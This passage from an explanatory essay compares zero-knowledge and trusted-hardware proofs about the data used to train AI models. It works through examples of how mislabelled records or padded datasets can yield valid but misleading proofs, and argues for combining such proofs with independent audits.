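where $\Delta W_j$ is the change in that layer and $v_j$ is a list of random-looking numbers derived partly from a secret tied to the signed description. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The company then proves that the signature is valid and that it calculated every $B_j$ correctly.

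At most, ZKPROV shows that the company had a signed description and used it in a calculation about its model. Namazi and colleagues say it also shows that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the authorised data, but the equations don't support that. A company could fine-tune on entirely different records, put the resulting $\Delta W_j$ into the formula and get a correct $B_j$. The paper's formal definition of a forgery covers only descriptions the authority never signed, so this wouldn't count as one.

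*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted hardware instead. Its software runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor that can both sign reports about themselves. One report can state the distribution of an attribute in a dataset with a particular hash, and another can state that training used a dataset with the same hash.

If the data fit in protected memory, the software hashes them once. Larger datasets stay on disk, where an attacker could change them during the run, so the software hashes each record as the program reads it. For BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, hashing each record this way raised the time to measure a distribution from 332 to 577 minutes. It added much less to training, because training takes longer to process each record. The design assumes that nobody physically tampers with the chips, and it relies on other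 defences against attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

Liang and colleagues test the model directly, without involving the dataset in the proof. The developer commits to the finished model before an auditor chooses some texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts the texts, without revealing its parameters. An auditor could use this to compare a model's loss on Yoruba and English medical questions. With suitable questions, this would be more direct evidence about the model than a proof about its data, though a model that predicts a text well may still give bad advice.

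| Work | What a successful check supports | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Most of the disclosed data went into the model | GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters | As little as 1.3% of the original training computation |
| Akgül and colleagues | Each adapter update used records from the committed dataset | Three sizes of adapter | 12, 17 or 31 seconds per step to prove, depending on the size, and under 0.2 seconds to verify the final proof |
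| Namazi and colleagues | The company had a signed description of a dataset | A model with 8 billion parameters | 1.5 seconds to prove in one table, 122 seconds in another |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | A known program produced this result from data with this hash | Training at 124 million parameters, fine-tuning at up to 8 billion | About 6% extra time for training and 2% for fine-tuning with data on disk |
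| Liang and colleagues | The committed model gets this score on the auditor's texts | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds to prove at 13 billion, for the operations covered |

Proving a long run is slow even with the faster zero-knowledge methods. Each step takes 17 seconds to prove for the middle size of adapter, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours.

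### A sound proof with a misleading result

Suppose a company proves that exactly 50% of its records are marked female and that it trained its model on those records. The proof is sound, but clerks recorded 20% of the women as men and 5% of the men as women.

If the true share of women is $w$, the recorded share is

$$0.8w + 0.05(1 - w) = 0.05 + 0.75w$$

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives

$$w = \frac{0.5 - 0.05}{0.75} = 0.6$$

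A dataset covers 1,000 people, 600 of them women. Clerks marked 480 of the women as female and, by mistake, 20 of the 400 men, so 500 records are marked female. A hospital reads a proof of this count and concludes that half of the people are women, when the true figure is 60%.

If the clerks had made the opposite mistakes, recording 5% of women as men and 20% of men as women, the proof would be just as valid, but the true share would be 40%. The hospital cannot tell from the proof which set of mistakes the clerks made.

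A verifier who knows both error rates can correct the figure. If $r$ is the recorded share, $a$ the proportion of women recorded as men, and $b$ the proportion of men recorded as women, then

$$w = \frac{r - b}{1 - a - b}$$

The company can prove $r$ from the data. To find $a$ and $b$, somebody has to compare the records with the people they describe.

### Which parts of fitness a computation can settle

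A proof can cover any property that a program can calculate from the committed data and other agreed inputs. Each such property leaves a related question that the program can't answer from those inputs:

| A program can check that | Someone still has to establish |
|---|---|
| 50% of records are marked female | whether the marks are right |
| the share matches a target of 50% | whether 50% is right for the people who will use the model |
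| no file has a hash on a list of known illegal images | whether the data contain illegal images nobody has listed |
| fewer than 1% of test questions share long passages with the corpus | whether reworded versions of the questions are in it |
| a named filter ran with a threshold of 3 | whether 3 was a sensible threshold |

Some of the questions on the right are factual, and their answers can become inputs to a proof. A hospital could confirm each patient's sex and sign the entry, and the company could then prove that half of its records have a signed "female" entry. The verifier would rely on the hospital's care instead of the clerks', which may well be an improvement. The target and the threshold are different because they depend on what the model is for. A national statistics office could sign the share of women in the population, but the developer of a breast-cancer model would have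 good reason to ignore it.

### Padding a dataset to meet a ratio

A required ratio also gives developers a reason to change the data until they pass. Suppose the company has records from 8,000 men and 2,000 women. It could reach 50% in several ways:

| Change | Records marked male | Records marked female | Real women in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include each woman's record four times | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
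| Delete 6,000 men | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Invent 6,000 women | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Mark 3,000 men as female | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

All four datasets would support a valid proof, but none contains more women than the original. Repeating records isn't always deceptive, since developers do much the same when they openly give a small group more weight. It is a problem when the verifier believes there are 8,000 different women.

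The verifier can ask the company to prove a stricter statement, such as that no two records have the same hash. This would expose exact copies, but not copies with one digit changed. If the hospital gave each patient a signed number, the company could prove how many different numbers were in the data, which would also expose invented patients. That proof wouldn't expose the relabelled men unless the hospital's signature also covered each patient's sex.

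Separate ratios can also hide gaps. A dataset could be half women and half people over 60, yet contain no women over 60. A verifier who cares about older women should ask for the share of each combination of age and sex.

### Combining a proof with an audit

Defenders of these proofs can reply that an independent auditor can check the records against the facts, so nobody has to rely on the recorded share alone. The company can then prove that the audited data were the data it used.

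In the example with the careless clerks, the auditor could draw 1,000 records at random from the committed data and confirm each patient's sex. If she found about 600 women, she could report that the true share of women is 60%, give or take three percentage points. She would sign that result together with the commitment, and the company would prove that it trained the model on the committed data. The hospital would learn the approximate true share, and the auditor would see only the sampled records.

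*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system for the company's part of this. The company commits to its dataset and model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and can then answer any question whose answer a program can calculate from either. An auditor who suspected padding could ask for the number of distinct patients as well as the share of women. The system was practical for simple recommendation models and image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models. For a large model, the company would probably have to use trusted hardware, and the hospital would have to trust the chip makers.

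Combining the proof with an audit is a good answer to the recorded-share problem, because the auditor looks for the errors the proof can't detect. But she has to check the facts independently, since rereading the clerks' entries would only confirm the recorded 50%. She also needs permission to contact patients or see their original files, which may be harder to get than the proof. Her result applies only to the committed data, so if the company later trains the model on new records, the hospital will need another audit and proof.
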